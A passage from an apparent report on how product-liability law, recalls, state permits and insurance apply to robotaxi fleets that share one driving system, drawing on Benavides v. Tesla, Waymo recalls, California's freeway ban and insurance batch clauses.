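| Design defect | The design itself is not reasonably safe | The shared weights steer cars into coned-off lanes |
| Failure to warn | The maker gives no adequate warning of a danger that is not obvious | Passengers do not learn that the car may stop on an elevated road |

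A learned behaviour that a company copies exactly into every car looks like a design defect. But no engineer chose the behaviour, just as Waymo did not intend its cars to drive between cones, so one could compare the training run that produced it to a factory process that went wrong.

The claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, made a similar argument. They suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, and that the judge should leave the question open because experts had not settled it. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under Florida law, a manufacturing defect is an error in making the particular product, not a problem throughout a product line, and the claimants had no evidence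 that the car's software differed from what Tesla intended.

That definition is well established in Florida. How it applies to learned behaviour is less certain, because "intended design" could mean the weights the company released or the behaviour its engineers specified. An exact copy of the weights can never have a manufacturing defect under the first meaning, but under the second, a claimant could point to a written requirement to stay out of closed lanes and show that the network violated it. Courts seem more likely to choose the first meaning, since the second would turn many ordinary software errors into manufacturing defects.

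The choice matters because a design defect is harder to prove. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes two tests that Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Florida juries must judge a design by the technical knowledge available when the company made the product.

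The size of a uniform fleet could affect the second test. Suppose a defect causes an average of $2,000 of harm per car per year, and a repair costs $4 million to develop and almost nothing to install. The repair would prevent $800,000 of harm a year in a fleet of 400 cars and $8 million in a fleet of 4,000. A jury might excuse the company with the smaller fleet for putting off the repair and blame the one with the larger fleet, even though their cars are equally dangerous. No court appears to have ruled on this for a robotaxi fleet.

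Warnings matter less when nobody is driving, because a passenger can do little about a bad lane choice and a pedestrian never sees the manual. But they were a serious issue in *Benavides*. Judge Bloom treated Tesla's on-screen messages as instructions, not warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning the risk of injury or death. The electronic manual did mention that risk, but the claimants' expert Mary Cummings, who also co-wrote the tests of Tesla cars described earlier, testified that drivers had difficulty finding the warnings in it. Judge Bloom left the jury to decide whether the warnings were adequate.

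Some claimants may not have to identify the fault. Florida courts let a jury infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reported that a Florida appeals court had upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. A court might apply the same presumption to a robotaxi that drives into a river, but choosing the wrong lane is less obviously a malfunction.

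### Judging a fleet by its average

A company whose cars crash far less often than human drivers will want a jury to consider that record. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, made the best-known argument for considering it in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He started from the fact that cars with the same operating system all drive in the same way. The fleet is therefore in effect one driver with a very long record, and that record measures how safely each car drives. On this view, a jury should judge the design by its performance over all its driving, and a single crash is weak evidence of that performance.

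He proposed that federal regulators require testing before sale to show that a driverless car is at least twice as safe as a conventional one. The manufacturer would also have to tell buyers about the remaining risk by disclosing the cost of insuring the car. A manufacturer that met these conditions would usually owe nothing for a crash in which the fully functioning system could not avoid harm. It would still be strictly liable for malfunctions, including programming bugs, and could be liable if it protected its customers at the expense of bystanders or broke the regulations.

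A jury judges the crash that happened without seeing the crashes the fleet avoided, so it may rule against a system that saves many lives.

But a good average doesn't necessarily defeat a claim about one avoidable defect. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes over some distance and the fleet had 20, five of which came from a defect that engineers could have repaired at little cost. The fleet had 80% fewer crashes than human drivers, but with the repair it would have had 15 crashes, or 85% fewer. Someone hurt in one of the five can accept the company's comparison with human drivers and still argue that it should have made the repair. Under the risk-utility test, the relevant comparison is between the fleet with the repair and the fleet without it.

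The company's record becomes more useful if the repair has side effects. For example, a car that gives more weight to cones may pass closer to lorries. If the change prevented five crashes but caused eight others, the total would rise from 20 to 23, making the claimant's alternative worse. A company could use its simulator to show this. The fleet's overall performance is therefore relevant to the case, but mainly for comparing possible designs.

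Geistfeld's exception for malfunctions may also cover defects shared by a whole fleet. NYU Law's summary of his article separates crashes caused by a malfunction of the operating system from those that occur even when it works as designed. A network that misreads every coned-off ramp could fit either category, because it works as trained but not as anyone wanted. If courts call that a malfunction, the company is strictly liable, and the fleet's average safety record is no defence.

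Other scholars would compare the car's conduct with a person's. Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), argued for negligence instead of strict liability once a company can show that its automated system is safer than people. A court would compare what the computer did in the particular situation with what a reasonable person would have done. Abbott thought the comparison should eventually be with a reasonable computer. William Widen and Philip Koopman, in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), proposed treating the ADS as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach.

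These proposals would make many claims simpler. Someone hit by a car in a closed lane would only have to show that a careful driver would have stayed out, without examining the weights or designing a better network. The company's low crash rate would not be a defence, just as 30 years of safe driving does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light. A human standard could be too lenient, though, when the car can detect things a person can't. If lidar detects a pedestrian in complete darkness and the car does not respond, the company should not escape liability merely because a person could not have seen anything.

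Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes a proposal that would avoid both comparisons. Manufacturers would pay for a national fund that compensates people for injuries regardless of fault. Claimants would no longer need to know whether all the cars had the same defect.

### The Tesla verdict

*Benavides* is a useful guide to how courts handle a shared design, though it concerned driver assistance rather than a driverless car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed from Autopilot's 45 mph limit to 62 mph, when he dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

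The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm for any of them. As with Waymo's flood incident, it is unclear whether a better sensor would have changed the outcome.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

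The claimants argued that the car should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. In its appeal brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that extra braking might have caused rear-end collisions. It also argued that Tesla could have reduced its liability by leaving Autopilot out, and that this incentive would discourage useful inventions. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages.

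Shared blame matters less when a car has no human driver. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes killed the driver, whose claim would have recovered nothing in most states under a division of fault like the one in that case. A robotaxi passenger does not supervise the car, so a company could rarely blame the passenger for a crash. It could still blame other drivers or a road crew that placed cones badly.

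### Earlier incidents as evidence

When many cars share a defect, earlier incidents may help later claimants show that the defect exists, or that the company had notice, meaning that it knew or should have known of the danger before the crash in question. American courts usually require the earlier incidents to be substantially similar to that crash.

In *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida admitted evidence of three earlier Autopilot crashes. One driver was watching a film, and another was asleep. Tesla objected that the cars were different models with different hardware and software. She decided that Tesla had not explained why these differences mattered for the purpose of the evidence, so the jury could weigh them. She excluded evidence of another 229 crashes because the plaintiffs had not supplied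 basic facts such as models, dates and any changes to Autopilot.

She partly reversed this a week later in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (2025). An NHTSA report covered 211 frontal crashes, and the plaintiffs could tell the jury about the ones that happened before McGee's, but only to show that Tesla had notice. Courts require less similarity between accidents for that purpose. NHTSA had found that the problem with driver attention existed regardless of model, year, hardware or software version. Tesla still objects to much of this evidence, and its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) lists the admission of dissimilar accidents as a reason for a new trial.

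Courts are stricter when the claimant uses other incidents as direct proof of a defect. In *Foster v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc. et al*, a case about a fire in a Honda CR-V, the judge gave the claimant the burden of showing that the other incidents were substantially similar. The claimant's expert had narrowed 60 fires in such cars to 17. The number of incidents can remain large if the fault is the same. In *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* (2017), one claimant wanted to present 60 other crashes allegedly caused by the same ignition switch defect.

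Notice usually concerns what a manufacturer knew when it sold the product. Judge Bloom noted that Tesla could send software to cars already on the road, so what it learned after selling McGee's car might count too. This point applies even more strongly to robotaxis, because Waymo can update or restrict its whole fleet. If someone had been hurt when Waymo's cars entered closed Bay Area lanes on 18 May 2026, the Phoenix incidents of 11 and 19 April would have been strong evidence of notice, even though they involved different cars in a different state. This is an inference from the reasoning in *Benavides*, since nobody was hurt and no court considered the question.

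### Does one verdict bind the company in the next case?

After a jury finds a driving model defective, the next claimant would like to rely on that finding instead of proving the defect again. This is called issue preclusion. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), federal courts may let someone who took no part in the first case use its findings against the company that lost. Many states also permit this, but Florida generally still requires the same parties in both cases, so a Florida verdict like the one in *Benavides* would probably not bind Tesla in suits by other people.

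Even where the law lets a new plaintiff rely on an earlier finding of defect, courts can refuse if the result would be unfair, for example because earlier verdicts conflict. Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). The issue also has to be the same in both cases, so a finding that Waymo's August 2025 release mishandled school buses would not establish that the November hotfix was defective too.

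The rule can work only against the company, because a victory over one claimant does not bind others who have had no chance to present their case. If a company has an independent 20% chance of losing each trial over the same defect, it has an 89% chance of losing at least one of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If one loss settled the issue for all other claimants, the company's wins in the other trials might have little effect, so courts have good reason to apply the rule carefully.

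Relying on one finding would also make the company's total losses less predictable. If the company faced 100 claims worth $1 million each, with a 50% chance of a jury finding a defect in each, and the juries decided independently, it would almost certainly pay between $35 million and $65 million. If one finding decided all the claims, it would pay either nothing or $100 million. The average is $50 million in both cases. With real juries, the spread of possible totals would fall somewhere in between, because they would see much of the same evidence.

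Florida has let many claimants rely on one set of findings before. In *Engle v. Liggett Group* (2006), the state's supreme court broke up a class action by smokers but let its members keep several of the jury's findings against the tobacco companies, including that cigarettes were defective. Each smoker then had to sue separately and prove that the cigarettes had harmed them.

When federal courts group injury claims, they usually use multidistrict litigation. One judge prepares similar cases from around the country for trial, and the lawyers often try a few first to see what the rest might be worth. Those results do not automatically bind the other claimants or the company. The General Motors ignition switch cases took this form, and by June 2017 GM had filed its thirty-third motion to limit what a jury could hear.

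Class actions, in which a few people represent a whole group, fit financial losses better than injuries, because everyone's injuries differ. A company may also be able to move its customers' claims from court to private arbitration, as Tesla's *Motion to Compel and Stay Pending Arbitration and Motion to Dismiss* (2022) sought to do with claims in a grouped driver-assistance case. Unlike pedestrians, robotaxi passengers may have accepted an arbitration clause in an app.

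Many cases never reach a finding. Tesla settled a series of other pending cases after the *Benavides* verdict and stopped using the name Autopilot, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). One verdict can therefore change what a company pays in later cases, even if it does not bind the courts that hear them.

### Punishing the same defect more than once

To win punitive damages in a Florida car design case, a claimant has to prove a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In June 2025, Judge Bloom let the *Benavides* claimants try, partly because federal investigators had recommended after a 2016 crash that Tesla restrict its system to the conditions it was designed for. There was also evidence that Tesla could have done so. McGee's car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months, and he could usually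 restore Autopilot by parking briefly.

Four months earlier, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. It found that the features were state of the art, met all industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings. Judge Bloom considered the evidence in her case stronger and more complete. The Eleventh Circuit may have to decide whether she was right to distinguish the two cases.

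The size of the punitive award is also in dispute. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber of Commerce argues that only Tesla's 33% share counts, which would lower the cap to about $128 million. It also argues that the Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of that share, about $43 million.

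A company with the same defect in thousands of cars is especially at risk of being punished repeatedly for it. The Supreme Court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, although it may consider such harm when judging how bad the conduct was. Florida also generally bars a second punitive award for the same course of conduct, unless a court finds that the first was totally insufficient. The first successful claimant in Florida could therefore receive punitive damages while later ones do not.

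A robotaxi company's conduct after the first few incidents would probably matter most. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after its cluster of incidents in the Bay Area, which would be good evidence against recklessness. A company that kept its cars on the road after similar incidents, despite having the data in its own logs, would have a much weaker defense.

### Compensation in Europe and Britain

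The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person does not have to classify the fault as a manufacturing or a design defect. When assessing whether a product is defective, a court can consider its ability to keep learning and any recall.

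The Directive also makes parts of a claim easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include driving logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

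Identical weights would be especially useful to European claimants. The Directive's introductory text allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This principle comes from a 2015 case on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, in which the EU's highest court did not require proof that each device had failed. A court might extend the principle to cars that run the same weights, but it would first have to decide whether a software release counts as a production series. The claimant would still have to show that the defect caused the crash. Compensation under the Directive does not include punitive damages.

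Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim without the victim having to prove a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, which may be the manufacturer. An insurer that has paid 50 people after the same software error has more reason and more money to investigate it than any one of them.

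The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The Act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. This standard applies to authorisation, so failing to meet it in one crash would not automatically decide a claim for damages.

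### What different hardware would change

In an entirely uniform fleet, a claimant can investigate one driving model and use the results for any car. Differences between the cars complicate this, though their effect depends on where the fault is:

| Difference | Likely effect on a claim | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| One car left the factory with a misaligned camera | A manufacturing defect, with no need to propose a better design | Settled definition |
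| The operator let one car's sensors deteriorate | Negligent maintenance, with little relevance to other cars | Settled principle |
| One model of chip gives wrong results | A design defect in every car with that chip | Inference from the rule on product lines |
| Each hardware class has its own weights | Claimants may have to prove a defect in each class | Inference |
| One class avoids a failure that another has | Evidence that a safer design was feasible | Settled principle, but untested for driving models |

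Small differences between cars can make some claims easier to prove. If a bent camera mount caused one car to fail to detect a pedestrian, the company could not defend itself by showing that the shared design was reasonable.

Differences between hardware classes are more likely to help the company. Suppose a sixth-generation car hits a road worker after 12 earlier incidents, nine involving the fifth generation and three the sixth. All 12 might be admissible to show notice, as in *Benavides*. But the claimant might be able to use only the three sixth-generation incidents to prove a defect in that generation, unless an expert could show that the fault was in software common to both. Waymo's flood recall would make that much easier, because it covered both generations under one description of the problem.

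Separate defects would also raise the cost of proof. If an expert analysis costs $1 million and 40 claimants share it, each claimant pays $25,000. If the fleet instead runs four driving models, each with a different defect that injured ten people, the claimants need four analyses and each claimant pays $100,000. Some would probably give up or settle for less, even though the company had injured the same number of people.

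If one hardware class is safer, claimants in the other cars could cite it as evidence of a feasible alternative design. A design already in use is better evidence than an expert's sketch. Federal courts generally do not admit repairs made after an injury as proof of a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. That restriction would not apply to a safer class that was on the road before the crash. California's courts do admit such repairs in strict liability cases.

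The company could still reply that the safer class came later or cost much more. Florida's rule on what was known at the time of manufacture would give it some protection for an older car, and under the EU Directive a product is not defective merely because a better one came later. These replies are fairly convincing if the newer cars have an extra lidar that would cost thousands of dollars to fit. They are much weaker if the difference is in the weights and the older computer could run the better version, because the company could then send it to every car within weeks.

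A claimant would also need to show that the apparently safer class really was safer. A class that has driven few miles could have a clean record by luck. A class that handles cones better might have more collisions in other situations, and the court would then have to compare whole designs again.

A company with several vehicle classes would collect this evidence in its ordinary safety work. If its logs showed that one class entered closed lanes five times as often as another, the company would have notice of both the danger and a possible remedy. The obvious response would be to restrict the worse class or give it the better software, and sharing the software would make the fleet more uniform again.

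## Recalls, permits and insurance for a whole fleet

When a person drives into a closed freeway lane, the police can fine them, the state can suspend their licence and the insurer can raise their premium, all without affecting other people who drive the same model of car. Nobody can single out one robotaxi in this way, because the same ADS drives every car in the fleet. A recall covers every copy of the ADS, the operating permit belongs to the company, and one insurance programme may have to cover the whole fleet.

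### A recall after a single event

US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA within five working days. The manufacturer must also notify owners and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can also order a recall after its own investigation. The law sets no minimum number of crashes before a recall. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use. What counts as significant depends partly on how much the part matters to safety.

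If engineers trace one wrong decision to the released code, every car with that code has the fault. The manufacturer doesn't have to estimate how many cars are affected, as it would after a few wheels broke. Waymo recalled 3,791 systems in May 2026 after one empty car drove into floodwater, and 4,488 in November after one collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic.

Waymo recalls the ADS, not the car, and a software release or a map change can determine which versions a recall covers. NHTSA's record of the 2025 recall for gates and chains covers fifth-generation software from before the release of 7 November 2024. The flood recall covers both generations of the ADS before the operating changes of 20 April 2026. By that definition, a car could stop running the recalled product within a day even though its weights had not changed.

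The five-day limit starts when the company decides that a safety defect exists, and reaching that decision can take longer than five days. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall four days after the event. For the freeway recall, the board asked for more information on 1 June and made its decision on 8 June, three weeks after seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter dates Waymo's report to 12 June, within the limit. The filings dated 17 June and 2 July are later, perhaps because Waymo revised the report.

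### When the operator owns every car

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to the owners, dealers order parts, and many owners never book the repair. Waymo had no owners or dealers to notify in the June recall, according to its filing with NHTSA, and it updated every driverless car within two weeks.

Owning the fleet also makes a broad recall cheap. Waymo would save almost nothing by showing that 3,871 cars didn't need a repair, while a carmaker that pays dealers $100 per repair would save nearly $400,000.

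A drawback of company ownership is that there are no outside owners to complain when a repair fails. Jeep owners sent NHTSA more than 200 complaints within days of the faulty Wrangler update. For Waymo's cars, outside evidence has to come from passengers, police, schools and other road users.

Waymo can also respond by restricting where its cars drive, but this doesn't complete a recall. Under federal law, the manufacturer is expected to repair or replace defective equipment. After the flood recall, NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied", even though every car already had the new operating limits. Waymo's recall for closed freeway lanes is at the same stage.

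A recall alone does not take cars off the road. States mostly decide who may operate driverless cars. In November, California stopped Waymo's freeway driving eight days before Waymo filed its recall for the same problem.

### California's order of 11 November 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state by restricting both of the company's driverless permits, one for its paid service and one for testing. The order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. Waymo can continue trips on surface streets and can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

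The DMV found that driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones. It cited the three cars near Burlingame and the car that tried to pass a police roadblock. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman pointed out that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May cluster.

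None of the freeway incidents involved a collision, so the repetition seems to have mattered more than the harm. A first cluster of incidents shows a regulator that the automated driver has a defect, and a second cluster after the repair also casts doubt on whether the company can tell when a defect is fixed.

The conditions for lifting the order cover more than the incidents. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will then decide whether freeway driving can resume, but it has set no timetable.

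Waymo itself extended the freeway pause to its other markets while it reviewed its performance, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). The pause was still in place on 30 November, when Rivers described the recalls, and Waymo had no final remedy.

A statewide freeway ban makes sense if every car runs the same driving software. Passengers in Los Angeles lose freeway trips because of mistakes made hundreds of miles away, but cars in Los Angeles would probably make the same mistakes. The ban's overall effect on harm is less clear, because some passengers will take longer trips on city streets and others will travel with human drivers, who also crash. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it can't show whether its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways.

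### Powers over a whole fleet

California adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. The rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars operate, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A regulator with these powers can stop a fleet's freeway driving without closing the whole service.

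Other parts of the rules address the company instead of the individual car. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, whereas one call during the San Francisco blackout lasted 53 minutes. Local officials can close an area electronically during an emergency, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The state is phasing in some of these provisions.

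A centrally controlled fleet has the advantage that a single instruction can move every car, but this also creates another shared dependency. If an official draws the boundary in the wrong place, or the cars all leave by the same narrow street, the instruction could cause a jam.

### Cruise in 2023 and China in 2026

California's earlier action against Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, went further. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. It cited the danger to the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

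Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later and recalled 950 cars in November. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A single car would take centuries to drive that far. Waymo's fleet, which was driving four million miles a week in February 2026, would take between two and a half weeks and about six months.

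Cruise lost both permits, according to a California State Assembly review of the state's permit holders, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Cruise was also accused of dishonesty, and a regulator that can't trust a company's account of one crash has little basis for deciding which of its cars are safe. The Cruise case is therefore an imperfect guide to what a shared defect alone would lead to.

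China responded to the Wuhan stoppage with the pause in approvals that San Vicente described, which applied to the whole industry and not just the company involved.

| | Cruise, California | Waymo, California | China after Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | One severe injury and a dispute about disclosure | Repeated entries into closed lanes, with no injuries | About 100 cars stopping at once |
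| What the authorities stopped | All driverless driving by Cruise | Driverless freeway driving by Waymo | New robotaxi approvals |
| What happened elsewhere | Cruise stopped driverless driving nationwide | Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide | The pause was national |
| How long it lasted | Cruise did not return to driverless service | Still in force on 30 November 2026 | Several months |

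An industry-wide pause on approvals weakens the case for building a different driving system. A competitor with its own software and servers might have kept its cars running on the night of the Wuhan stoppage, but it would still have had to wait for its next approval.

### Why pooling fails for a shared defect

Insurance works by pooling many independent losses, so that the yearly total stays predictable. A shared defect breaks this, because the claims arrive together.

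The earlier example of 4,000 cars can show what this costs. Its average bill was $36.5 million a year, however the fleet was divided. Suppose an insurer wants enough money to pay all the claims in 99 years out of 100, and has to earn 10% a year on whatever it holds above the average claims. Leaving out its other expenses, it would need these amounts:

| | Money needed | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
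| Independent cars | $41 million | $37 million |
| One shared driver | $205 million | $53 million |
| Four classes, independent defect days | $125 million | $45 million |
| Four classes, 90% of defect days in common | About $210 million | $54 million |

The shared defect raises the premium by over 40%, even though the average number of claims stays the same. Splitting the fleet into four independent classes removes about half of the extra cost. If the classes share 90% of their defect days, splitting saves the insurer nothing at this level of safety.

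Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the chance that one cause produces many claims at the same time, on one policy or across several. They already manage this risk for natural disasters. A home insurer, for example, tracks how many of the houses it covers stand on the same flood plain and limits the total. A robotaxi insurer would need to know which cars run which software release, a list that changes with every update, and whether two operators it insures depend on the same chip or cloud service.

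Accumulation, meaning many claims from a single event, matters relatively more when a fleet has a good safety record. In a study published in December 2024, researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. At four million miles a week, the same rate would give about 90 claims a year. A single day with 200 claims would produce more claims than two ordinary years, so an insurer that based its price on the average alone could be badly wrong.

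### One event or 200

How much an insurer pays also depends on how the policy counts events. A per-occurrence limit is the most the insurer will pay for one event. A deductible is the part of each event's cost that the insured company pays. A batch clause treats all claims from the same defect as one event, often dated to the first claim.

Suppose one defect leads to 200 claims of $100,000 each. The policy has a limit of $5 million per occurrence on top of a $50,000 deductible, and no annual limit.

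| | Counted as one event | Counted as 200 events |
|---|---|---|
| Total claims | $20 million | $20 million |
| Deductibles | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Insurer pays | $5 million | $10 million |
| Amount above the limit | $14.95 million | None |
| Company pays in total | $15 million | $10 million |

With a batch clause, the company pays $5 million more. But the clause saves it money when the defect leads to fewer than 100 claims. With 20 claims, for example, the company pays one $50,000 deductible if they count as one event, or 20 deductibles totalling $1 million if they count separately. At 100 claims, it pays $5 million either way. Above that, when the company most needs insurance, the clause leaves it worse off.

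Many policies also limit the total the insurer pays in a year. If that limit were $5 million, the insurer would pay $5 million for the 200 claims however it counted them.

If the clause also assigns every claim to the year of the first one, claims that arrive after the company renews its policy still count against the old policy's limit. The company therefore cannot get more cover for a known defect by buying a larger policy the following year.

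Without a batch clause, a court may have to decide what counts as one event, and a lot of money can depend on the answer. After the 2001 World Trade Center attacks, the leaseholder and its insurers disputed whether the two aircraft had caused one occurrence or two. The insurance covered about $3.5 billion per occurrence. Juries found one occurrence for some insurers and two for others because the policy wordings differed.

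American courts usually look for the cause of the losses. An insurer could argue that one set of weights caused all 200 claims. The operator could reply that each car met a different scene and each crash had its own cause. The insurer's argument seems stronger if all the cars misread the same row of cones on one night than if the incidents happened over six weeks in several cities.

An update can make it even harder to tell whether claims belong to the same batch. When cars pass school buses illegally both before and after a repair, the claims form one batch if the repair left the original fault in place, but probably two if a new fault caused the later claims. Engineers would have to investigate the software before anyone knew how much the policy would pay.

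### Insurers' limits on AI losses

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, had prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Chubb was willing to cover some AI losses but excluded incidents that affect many clients at once, to limit accumulation risk.

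These changes were mainly about general business policies and mistakes by tools such as chatbots. Motor liability insurance would normally cover a robotaxi crash, so the new exclusions probably don't remove the basic insurance for a collision. They could matter more when cars cause losses without hitting anything, for example if hundreds block a city and businesses claim for lost trade. Excluding any use of AI would make a motor policy almost worthless to a robotaxi company, so its insurer has to price the driving system's risk instead of excluding it.

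California law requires a company with driverless cars to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The amount does not increase with the size of the fleet. It would cover 50 claims of $100,000, a quarter of those in the example.

Robotaxi operators publish little about who carries the rest of the risk. In 2017 Waymo arranged insurance for its passengers' injuries and lost property through the start-up Trov, and a company in the Munich Re group provided the cover. Swiss Re's analysis of Waymo's claims doesn't establish that it insures the fleet. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, can pay many losses itself. The $15 million in the example would be a small expense for Alphabet, but it might bankrupt a smaller company that licensed a driving system.

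Unlike an operator with a single fleet, a large insurer can spread the losses from one operator's defect days across its other business, such as insurance against house fires and storms. This works only if the possible loss is small compared with everything else it insures. The obvious way to ensure that is a firm limit on the payout, which leaves the operator to cover any losses above the limit.

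### What separate hardware classes could narrow

A company with several hardware classes would like authorities and insurers to treat each class separately. To limit a recall to one class, it would have to show that the fault depends on something only that class has. If only the older of two cameras failed to detect cones beyond a certain distance, the company could reasonably recall only the class that uses it. Waymo's June freeway recall left out the sixth generation only because it had not been cleared for freeways, so it is not an example of this.

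The California DMV did not list hardware class among the possible restrictions when it announced the new rules, although limits on fleet size or location could have a similar effect. A company could ask to return one class to freeways first. If that class drove past 300 varied closures without a mistake, and those closures resembled the ones in ordinary service, the company could be 95% confident that the class failed at fewer than about one closure in 100. A regulator would still have to decide whether a failure rate just under 1% was acceptable when people are working behind the cones.

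The financial effect could be largest in insurance. Suppose the 200 claims come from four hardware classes, with 50 claims each. If each class has a separate defect and therefore a separate batch, the insurer pays $4.95 million for each one:

| | One batch | Four batches |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays | $5 million | $19.8 million |
| Company pays | $15 million | $200,000 |

The same injuries would cost the company 75 times as much if they came from one defect. The company would therefore have a strong reason to call the defects separate, and the insurer would have just as strong a reason to look for a common one. An insurer that foresaw this dispute would probably add a yearly limit or charge more for the four classes.

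A fault in shared software would defeat the company's argument in all three settings. If both generations give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, they have the same defect even though their cameras differ. NHTSA would expect a recall of both, a regulator would have no reason to exempt either, and the insurer could count all the claims as one batch. The insurer could also cite a joint recall like the one for floods as evidence of a single cause.
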